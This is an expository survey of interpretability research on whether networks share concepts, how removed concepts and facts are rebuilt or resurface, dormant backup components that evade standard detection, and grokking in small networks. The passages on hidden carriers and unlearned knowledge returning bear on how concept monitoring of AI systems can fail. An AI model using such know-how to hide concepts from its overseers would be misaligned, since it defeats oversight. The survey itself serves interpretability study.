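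2. Full coverage of its carriers. The experiment must look for everything in the network that does the concept's work, and must have some way of detecting what it missed. This comes from the Doppelgänger problem.
3. Survival of a shift. The interpretation must still hold, or researchers must be able to update it, after the network reorganises its concepts. This comes from diasystemic novelty.
4. An answer key. Someone must know independently what the network represents, so that they can score the interpretation. This comes from the demand for feedback that faul_sname made of theory, and from the koan's warning that good predictions don't guarantee understanding.

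*Abstraction Alignment* does poorly on all four. The taxonomy supplies the concepts in advance, the method doesn't examine the network's internals, and the image experiment studied one finished network. The taxonomy isn't an answer key either, because it records how people classify the photographs rather than how the network does. The forecasting experiment would do better, because it would study a shift and its restrictions on access would test whether researchers can detect an idea in many places. It would still need an answer key, because the researchers would have to know when Bayesian reasoning had begun to spread.

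The first and last tests conflict, because anyone who has the answer key already knows the concept. Researchers can reduce this conflict by having one group train a network on a problem whose solution they know, and another group interpret the network without being told the solution. The concept is then unfamiliar to the interpreters, although not to humanity. For a concept no human has, the closest substitute for an answer key may be Benson-Tilsen's own standard of understanding, which is whether people who have learned the concept can use it to do something they couldn't do before.

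## Do an image network and a language network learn the same concepts?

Nobody has found a perfect one-to-one match between the features of an image network and those of a language network, a comparison faul_sname proposed in 2024. Researchers have found partial agreement, but they dispute how much of it remains under proper controls. Most also measured something looser than a correspondence between features.

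### Comparing networks that share no coordinates

A layer of an image network might describe each picture with 1,000 numbers, called activations, while a layer of a language network describes each caption with 4,000. The seventh number in one list has no connection with the seventh in the other, so researchers compare how each network relates items to one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an apple and an orange. If two networks agree, the image network's activations for the two pictures should be about as similar to each other as the language network's activations for the two words. The table of these similarities for every pair of items is called a kernel. Rotating all of a network's activations together would change the numbers but not the kernel.

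Most of the current debate concerns a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take n items that both networks can process, such as n pictures with their captions. For each item i, find the k other items whose activations are most similar to it in the first network, and call this set A(i). Do the same in the second network to get B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

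overlap = average over all items i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

In an invented example with n = 5 and k = 2, the image network's apple has a similarity of 0.7 with the orange, 0.6 with the basketball, 0.4 with the banana and 0.1 with the tennis racket. Its two nearest neighbours are therefore the orange and the basketball. In the language network they are the orange and the banana. One of the two neighbours matches, so the apple scores 0.5.

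| Item | Nearest two in the image network | Nearest two in the language network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | orange, basketball | orange, banana | 0.5 |
| Orange | basketball, apple | apple, banana | 0.5 |
| Banana | orange, apple | apple, orange | 1 |
| Basketball | orange, apple | tennis racket, orange | 0.5 |
| Tennis racket | banana, basketball | basketball, orange | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6, but two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average because each item has only four possible neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the general chance level as k/(n − 1). The score also doesn't show why the networks differ. That requires reading the lists, where the image network puts the basketball with round fruit and the language network puts it with sports equipment.

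Neighbour overlap ignores how far away the neighbours are, but two other common measures use the whole kernel. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the averages from both kernels, multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the kernels' overall sizes, so that identical kernels score 1. The largest patterns of variation dominate CKA, so two networks can score high on it and still differ in the smaller ones.

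None of these measures identifies features. If two kernels were identical, the two sets of activations would differ only by a rotation or reflection, and every direction in one network would have a counterpart in the other. If the score shows only a partial match, a direction in one network may have no counterpart in the other.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Huh and colleagues, started the current work on this question. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and text correspond to the shadows. If the hypothesis is true, someone who understood one capable network's concepts would have a good start on understanding any other's.

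The main experiment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. It compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image network with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language network. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of image networks. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, though chance would give about 0.01. The paper leaves open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences. In a separate comparison of 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

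Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world made of discrete events, in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. In this world, its similarities converge, up to a constant, on the pointwise mutual information of the events:

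PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

Suppose red and orange each make up 10 percent of observations, and 3 percent of neighbouring pairs are red followed by orange. If the colours were independent, 1 percent of pairs would be, so the ratio is 0.03/0.01 = 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. The ratio is the same for a learner that sees coloured pixels and one that reads colour words, so both end up with the same kernel.

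Real images and sentences leave out some information about what they represent. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. They expect that the amount of information two networks' inputs share limits how closely the networks can agree. Consistent with this, more detailed captions produced higher agreement scores.

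*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the theory to networks trained separately on different kinds of data, proving that they learn the same representation up to a rotation if both kinds of data depict one world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which may be why they match image networks only partly. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained under conditions closer to the theorem's, matched image networks better than language models 660 times its size did. So a language model's low score may reflect how it was trained as well as what text can convey.

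### What survives better baselines

Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which large networks can look more alike than they are. First, CKA gives even unrelated networks a positive score when the activations have many dimensions and the researchers use few items, and this score rises with the number of dimensions. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, the researchers report the highest of 768 scores.

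They correct the scores by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, if s = 0.30 and τ = 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

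Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

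In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours agree in detail. The ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items are the closest 1 percent, and they may not be very close. The researchers kept the same test items but searched much larger collections for their neighbours. For one image network and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, and some decline is expected because a larger collection makes the test stricter. But pairs of image networks, and pairs of language models, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. When the neighbourhoods grew to 1 percent of each collection, the agreement between image and text remained stable.

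For one photograph of a car, the image network's nearest neighbour in a large collection is another car in the same pose, while the language network's is a caption about the same model of car. This looks like a small ontology mismatch, since both networks have a category of cars but divide it up differently.

Even if the networks organise what they know in the same way, this example could arise because the captions leave out the pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object category. Longer captions improved the agreement between the image and language networks, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Different language models ordered the pictures within a category very similarly, so the details in the captions weren't just noise.

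Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks share coarse categories but not fine structure. Their own RSA results don't fit this conclusion neatly. Within single categories, agreement between image and text networks was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement among image networks. Between category averages, it was hardly different, at about 84 percent. It was much lower, at 51 to 58 percent, only when they ranked all the pictures together.

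They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and overlap with an image network was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened those detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean and informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with overlap.

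With good captions, the best pairs of image and language networks had an overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. They overlapped more than the image and text halves of CLIP, which learned together to match pictures with captions. This is a reason not to treat overlap as a measure of how well one network's representations can be translated into another's.

The revised evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank possible criteria for agreement by strength. They rank the convergence in the Platonic hypothesis as the strongest, and the neighbour overlap used as evidence for it as among the weakest.

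### Translation without paired examples

A stronger test is to build the translation, as de Blanc did for small world models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with real networks. It uses text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole passage. Its method, vec2vec, converts one model's embeddings into another's and is trained without any passage embedded by both models.

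Each model gets its own adapter into a shared space and another adapter out of it. Training combines several demands:

- A second network tries to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator has to fool it.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and returns to its own model should come back nearly unchanged.
- The same should hold for one that goes to the other model and back.
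- Similarities between passages should survive the translation.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short passages from Wikipedia-based question-and-answer data. They then embedded new passages with both models and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates to each translated embedding was the other model's embedding of the same passage. In 14 of the 20 directions they tested, the nearest candidate was almost never the right one without translation, but it was right 82 to 100 percent of the time with translation. In the other six directions, the models' embeddings were already so compatible that translation was unnecessary. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts.

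The translators did much worse on some unfamiliar material. On hospital records, one translator found the right match only 1 percent of the time, although its translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to their targets (1 means the same direction). Hospital records are probably so similar that an approximate translation is close to thousands of them.

This is impressive evidence that text models share a lot of structure, and it shows that it is possible to find a translation without paired examples. But these experiments compared models trained on text for similar purposes, so they are much weaker evidence that image and language networks share structure. The method also translates whole vectors, so someone who wanted to find "diamond" would still need to know which part of either vector represents it.

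### One dictionary for several networks

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing individual features. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on three image networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Each training step picks one network at random, converts its activations for a batch of pictures into a short list of active features, and uses that list to reconstruct all three networks' activations for the same pictures. A feature that helps to reconstruct all three is a candidate for a shared concept.

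The shared features included colours, textures, parts of objects and whole objects. Examples were curves, an animal's haunch and the faces in a crowd. Features shared by more of the networks tended to be more important. The joint training found some shared features that separate autoencoders had missed. Some other features appeared to be specific to DINOv2.

This is the closest approach so far to the original proposal, and it doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. People still had to recognise what the features stood for. The training also favours features that work for every network, so it probably understates the differences between networks. Dictionaries can miss features, and two dictionaries trained on the same network can differ, so a feature that seems to belong to only one network isn't clear evidence of a mismatch.

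All three networks processed images, so the study didn't compare images with language. Extending the method to a language model would require captions, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct every network's activations for the same item. The results would then depend on which details the captions include.

### Agreement between networks and agreement with people

Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't show that they use human concepts. They could share a concept that people lack, or both lack a distinction that people care about. Researchers have to compare the networks with people separately, and some evidence from such comparisons exists. Huh and colleagues found that language models' arrangements of colours resemble human colour perception, as does an arrangement based on which colours occur together in photographs. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025)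 reports that the structure shared by image and language networks reflects subtle distinctions in line with human judgements.

The difficulty is that people made nearly all of the data. They decide what to photograph, which pictures to publish and what to write about them. If people are interested in dogs, both networks will receive plenty of material that distinguishes dogs from other things. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect broad agreement on categories anyway, because the internet data overlap. The colour result has the same weakness, because people who see colours wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit the human eye. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in AI research, where researchers often try to build systems that think like people.

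This confound is partly helpful with today's networks, because human concepts are easier to find in a network that absorbed them from human data. But the agreement might not last in a system that learned mainly from its own experiments, and ontology identification becomes more important as systems learn less from human examples.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more basic objection, based on what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network enters the same state for horses and for cows seen at dusk, it's unclear whether that state represents horses or "horses or cows at dusk". The paper argues that without a criterion for what a state represents, measured agreement may partly reflect accidental correlations. Shuffled baselines help rule out chance, but they don't show what a state represents. Two networks could agree on every diamond in a test set and still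 differ over diamonds made of carbon-14, if the test set contained none.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts convergence even without human data. According to the hypothesis, most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away, so a short summary contains nearly all the information that is useful at a distance. For example, the air in a sealed room has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure give someone outside almost all the information they could use. Wentworth predicts that a wide variety of minds will learn such summaries, and proposes that many everyday human concepts are among them.

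*Natural Latents* makes part of the idea precise. It defines a natural latent as a variable that meets two conditions, at least approximately. The unknown bias of a coin flipped a thousand times is an example. Once you know the bias, seeing some of the flips doesn't help you predict the others, and you can estimate the bias quite well from any few hundred flips. If two agents make the same predictions, these conditions guarantee a translation between their variables. An image network and a language network predict different things, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

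The hypothesis would explain why such networks agree about broad categories. Many parts of a picture show that an animal is a dog, and many sentences about the animal depend on that fact. The position of its legs affects the picture but seldom the text. But human-made data would produce the same pattern even if the hypothesis were false, because people write about an animal's species more often than the position of its legs. The present results therefore do little to distinguish the two explanations.

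### A stricter experiment

A better experiment would train two networks on the same simulated world through different sensors, without captions, labels or other text. One network might receive camera images, and the other only sounds and collision forces. The researchers who built the world would know which of its properties affect both sensors and which affect only one. A second team, without this information, would look for features in each network and match them using recordings made at different times. They would report unmatched features as well as matches. They would also change matched features in both networks and check whether their predictions changed in corresponding ways.

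The simulator records every property at every moment, so the builders could count false matches as well as missed ones. None of the studies above can do this for concepts, although Jha and colleagues can do it for whole embeddings. The experiment would also meet the test of an unfamiliar concept, at least for the second team.

To check whether the second team had found every carrier of a concept, such as an object's weight, the builders could delete the features the team had matched and train a probe to predict weight from the remaining activations. Success would show that the team had missed a carrier, but failure would be weaker evidence that it had found them all, because the remaining carriers might take a form that the probe can't read. To test whether the matches survive a shift, the builders could change a law of the simulated world, continue training both networks, and see which matches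 still held.

This design would be a good test of matching methods but a poor test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Programmers usually build a simulated world out of objects with weights and colours, so two networks that both learned about objects might only have recovered the programmers' ontology. Recordings from weather radar and seismometers would reflect fewer human choices, but nobody could supply a full answer key for them.

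## Removing a concept and looking for what takes its place

In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, Benson-Tilsen predicts that a mind punished for thinking about X, or stripped of its concept of X, will by default rebuild that understanding elsewhere. Deleting a concept from a network is the most direct way to test this. Several groups have removed concepts, components or facts from language models and checked what came back, though not to test his prediction.

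### A version of the prediction that could fail

Suppose researchers want to remove the concept of a place from a language model. They delete every part they can find that responds to place names. They then check that the model does badly on sentences where it matters that a word names a place. Next they train the model further on ordinary text, which mentions places but doesn't label them, while keeping the deleted parts at zero. The hypothesis is that performance on those sentences will recover through parts that didn't carry the concept before.

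A result would count against the hypothesis if the model's performance stayed low after the concept was removed, while a copy with equally large random deletions recovered. One such result wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because Benson-Tilsen predicts only what happens by default, but the same result across many concepts and networks would. The refutation has to come from the model's behaviour, not from a failure to find a new carrier. If the model recovered, something in the network would still be performing the removed concept's function, and researchers who found no new carrier would have to conclude that they had missed it.

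Recovery could also occur because the researchers overlooked an existing carrier, either one that was active from the start or a backup that does nothing until the main carrier fails. Both would be problems for anyone who wants to monitor the concept, but the network wouldn't have built them in response to the deletion. Testing the model immediately after the deletion, before any retraining, helps to tell these cases apart.

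### Relearning place names

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on three small language models. They trained the models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. To find the neurons for places, they compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words, and ranked the neurons by the difference. They set the weights of the top half to zero and then retrained the models on the original task.

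They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fraction of names a model finds with the fraction of its answers that are correct. For DistilBERT, F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. The concept also seemed to have moved. The last layer's share of the neurons that responded most to places fell from 22 to 9 percent, while layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 percent. But this measure ranks neurons, so some would come top even in a network with no concept of place.

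Neurons that took on the deleted concept tended to have represented something similar before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship isn't clear. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues interpret this as the neuron relearning places while keeping some of its old meaning. But most of these words are nationalities or regional adjectives rather than places, so the neuron represents places only partly, at best.

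The experiment is a weak test of the prediction because the retraining data labelled the place names. The researchers taught the network the concept again, so it didn't have to rebuild the concept to understand something else. The deletion was also very crude. In DistilGPT2, removing the supposed place neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, which suggests the ranking didn't pick out the neurons that mattered most for the task. After eight passes of retraining, the model with the place neurons removed scored 0.507, higher than before the deletion, so some of its recovery probably came from the extra training.

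### Compensation without retraining

Networks can also compensate for a deletion immediately. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs recorded on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original answer.

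When they did this to layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Researchers call this self-repair. It can't be the rebuilding that Benson-Tilsen predicts, because the network's weights never changed, so whatever compensated was already there. McGrath and colleagues measured only the effect on the answer, which leaves open whether the later layer replaces the missing features or just makes up for their effect on the output.

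Self-repair isn't universal. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that TabPFN 2.5, a model for tabular data, typically doesn't recover when researchers disrupt its early layers.

The best-documented backup components are in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) help to produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The contribution of eight backup heads had roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57, which confirms that they were partly compensating for the deleted heads.

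A backup like this can be impossible to detect in an undamaged network. Suppose a primary part supplies 1 unit of some signal, and a backup supplies whatever is missing. While the primary works, deleting the backup has no effect, and neither does deleting an irrelevant part. The two differ only after the primary is gone, when deleting the backup removes the whole signal. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant part in its activation, in the effect of small changes to it and in the effect of deleting it.

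Their method therefore measures each candidate twice:

growth = (effect of deleting it after the primaries are gone) − (effect of deleting it while they are present).

In GPT-2 small, the researchers' method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best standard method they tested on the undamaged network did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers instead deleted three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, their method's figure fell to 40 percent. The evidence is weaker outside this example. Across 12 further cases, the rank correlation between a head's score and how much it actually contributed to the repair was positive in 11, but averaged only 0.12.

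A rival account holds that most self-repair involves no replacement. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons gradually, using a dose λ, instead of deleting it. If a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, λ = 1 leaves it at 3, λ = 0 sets it to the neutral value of 2, and λ = −1 sets it to 1. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way to delete it, corresponds to λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it.

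They found that a later component's contribution E to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the normal model, where λ = 1, the component contributes −0.5, which counts against the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5, so it appears to take over, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. If they are right, a component that appears to take over may have no separate concept of truth, because its response depends on the signal from the core.

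Their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and other work suggests that more than one process is involved. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) deleted ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, in the small model Pythia-410M. The backup heads responded more strongly, while a separate mechanism that normally suppresses copying weakened almost to nothing. Components also often oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer has just written. A deletion can therefore stop a correction as well as trigger a replacement.

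### Whether erased facts come back

Research on unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge, is closer to the "punishing" half of the prediction. One standard method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with this and two other common methods quickly regained the forgotten material when researchers trained them on it again. A newer method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining the model without the material. A model that relearns something faster than one that never knew it has probably kept some trace of it.

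According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), recent studies consistently find that unlearned models still reveal information they were meant to forget, for instance when someone rephrases a question or asks it in another language. This happens without retraining, so the information must have survived the unlearning in a form that the original questions no longer retrieved.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which made a model forget facts about five topics and then retrained it on the forgotten facts from two of them. Accuracy on the other three topics was 5 percent after 200 training steps and rose only to 15 percent after 1,000. In another test, the model forgot the answers to 20 questions on a single topic, and retraining it on up to ten of those answers brought back at most one of the others. Both tests measured facts that were left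 out of the retraining, which is fairer than supplying the answers again.

The lasting removal of facts is still little evidence about whether a removed concept would return, so it isn't a good test of Benson-Tilsen's prediction, which depends on the mind needing X to understand other things. A model can work well without an isolated fact, and it usually can't infer that fact from others. Working without the concept of a place would be much harder, because so much ordinary text depends on it.

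### One word and two features

Sometimes the second carrier appears only in the tool that researchers use to read the network. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines whether sparse autoencoders have features for the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 3 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", although Gemma could spell the word and an ordinary probe classified it correctly.

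On "short", a different feature was active. Feature 1085 responds to variants of that one word, and its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction. That is about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510, which must therefore be around 0.6. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so the two add similar amounts of the first-letter signal:

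- Feature 6510: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- Feature 1085: 5 × 0.12 = 0.6

Deleting feature 1085 reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter far more than deleting any other feature did. When the researchers subtracted from the feature the part that lay along the probe's direction, deleting what was left had no significant effect. So for this word, a feature that seems to mean "short" also encodes that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

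Absorption happens because training penalises autoencoders for using many features. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Representing both separately takes two activations of 1, which add up to 2. But "short" always starts with S, so a single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the input equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. In a toy experiment with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only alongside another.

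Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where a single feature replaces the main feature and the main feature does not activate at all. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the network has copied the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt.

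The split for "short" seems to be in the dictionary rather than in Gemma. One probe direction works for "short" as well as for other S words, and removing that direction removes the effect. A researcher who relied on feature 6510 would still miss the word. The copying after layer 17 is different because the network itself moves the information elsewhere, so a search that checked only the original word would fail.

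### How close these cases come to Doppelgängers

The backup heads in GPT-2 are the clearest example of a second carrier. Standard methods did not reveal them, even though they are an easy case. They do the same job as the primary heads and affect the same output, so anyone who understands the primary heads knows what to look for. The counterweights fit Benson-Tilsen's definition less well if they only react to a signal from elsewhere. The absorbed first letter of "short" fits worst, since the network appears to have just one direction for it.

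His definition also includes carriers that are implicit, diffuse or made of different concepts. As an example of the last kind, he cites Steven Byrnes's suggestion that some people with autism may understand emotions through general-purpose analysis rather than mental machinery specialised for emotions. Both kinds of understanding could lead someone to conclude that a friend is upset, though the two kinds might have few parts in common.

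A language model could likewise lose its concept of a place and keep hundreds of separate habits, such as predicting that Damascus has a mayor, that trains stop there and that its weather changes. Together these habits would produce most of the behavior that the concept had produced, but no single neuron would stand for "place", and deleting any one habit would have little effect. None of the experiments above shows a network doing this. They also rank neurons, heads or dictionary features one at a time, so they are poorly suited to finding such a set of habits.

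### What a search for every carrier would have to show

Researchers who claimed to have found every carrier of a concept in a model could test this by deleting them all. The model should then do no better on tasks that need the concept than a model that never learned it. It should also relearn the concept no faster than that other model would learn it. Its other abilities should remain, because otherwise the researchers might just have broken the network, as Lo and colleagues nearly did to DistilBERT.

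Even the first condition is hard to establish, because nobody can list every task that needs the concept of a place. Backups add another difficulty, because they may have backups of their own. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can be tested one at a time, but there are 487,344 possible sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this work for a given set of primaries, and researchers could repeat it after each round of deletions. But each round would still depend on whether they deleted the right parts in the previous one, as the test with the wrong three heads shows.

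A failed search is stronger evidence that no other carrier exists when the method is more likely to detect one. Suppose researchers think there is an even chance that a network has another carrier, and their method would detect it 30 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that one exists falls only from 50 to 41 percent. If the method would detect it 95 percent of the time, the probability would fall to about 5 percent.

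Researchers could measure the detection rate by having one team plant several kinds of carriers, including diffuse ones, for a second team to find. The documented heads in GPT-2 give a rough idea of the rate for one kind of spare. These experiments don't give a rate for carriers that are diffuse or composed differently, so failing to find any is very weak evidence that a network has none.

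## Small networks that learn group multiplication

Searching for every carrier of a concept is much easier when a network is tiny and researchers can run it on every possible input. Since 2023, several teams have analyzed tiny networks that do calculations in group theory, a branch of algebra. The teams knew the correct answers but disagreed about which mathematical ideas the networks used to reach them. Two teams studied the same task with the same network design and published incompatible explanations. This work is a good test of the streetlight objection because it shows what happens when people who know the relevant mathematics look for it in a network.

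### Groups

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. When you combine three elements in a row, the result must be the same whichever neighbouring pair you combine first. The set must include an identity, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. Every element must also have an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity.

The hours on a clock form a group under addition mod 12, where nine plus five is two because the count starts again after twelve. The permutations of a row of objects, meaning all the ways to rearrange them, form another group, in which the order of combination matters. For example, swapping the first two of three cards and then reversing the row turns ABC into CAB, while reversing and then swapping gives BCA. The group of all permutations of five objects, S₅, has 120 elements. Mathematicians often call a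 group's combining rule multiplication, even when it is addition.

In these experiments, a network receives two group elements as arbitrary labels and has to identify their product. The labels don't show that 4 comes after 3, or that two permutations differ by one swap, so the network can learn such relations only from examples.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition mod 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the same kind as today's language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these sums, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could solve the rest. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The team used their explanation of how the finished network works to track its progress before it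 could solve the remaining sums.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is an angle of w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network goes through four steps:

1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
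3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

On the clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

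With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn of 113. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used both of these frequencies, along with 41, 42 and 52.

The researchers were surprised to find periodic patterns throughout the network. The formula above, with the five frequencies, explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the other patterns in the scores seem to have been noise.

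### Permutations as matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that rotation is a special case of a more general method. The method comes from representation theory, where each element of a group is replaced with a matrix, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations. For shuffles of five cards, they can be 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones that rearrange a column of five numbers.

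On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is right, its inverse undoes ab, and the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started. The right answer scores 5, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 3.

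Mathematicians break such matrices down into smaller, irreducible representations. The network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in most detail seemed to use two. The "sign" representation gives each permutation a single number, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation is a 4 × 4 version of the card matrices, and each of its traces is one lower than that of the corresponding card matrix.

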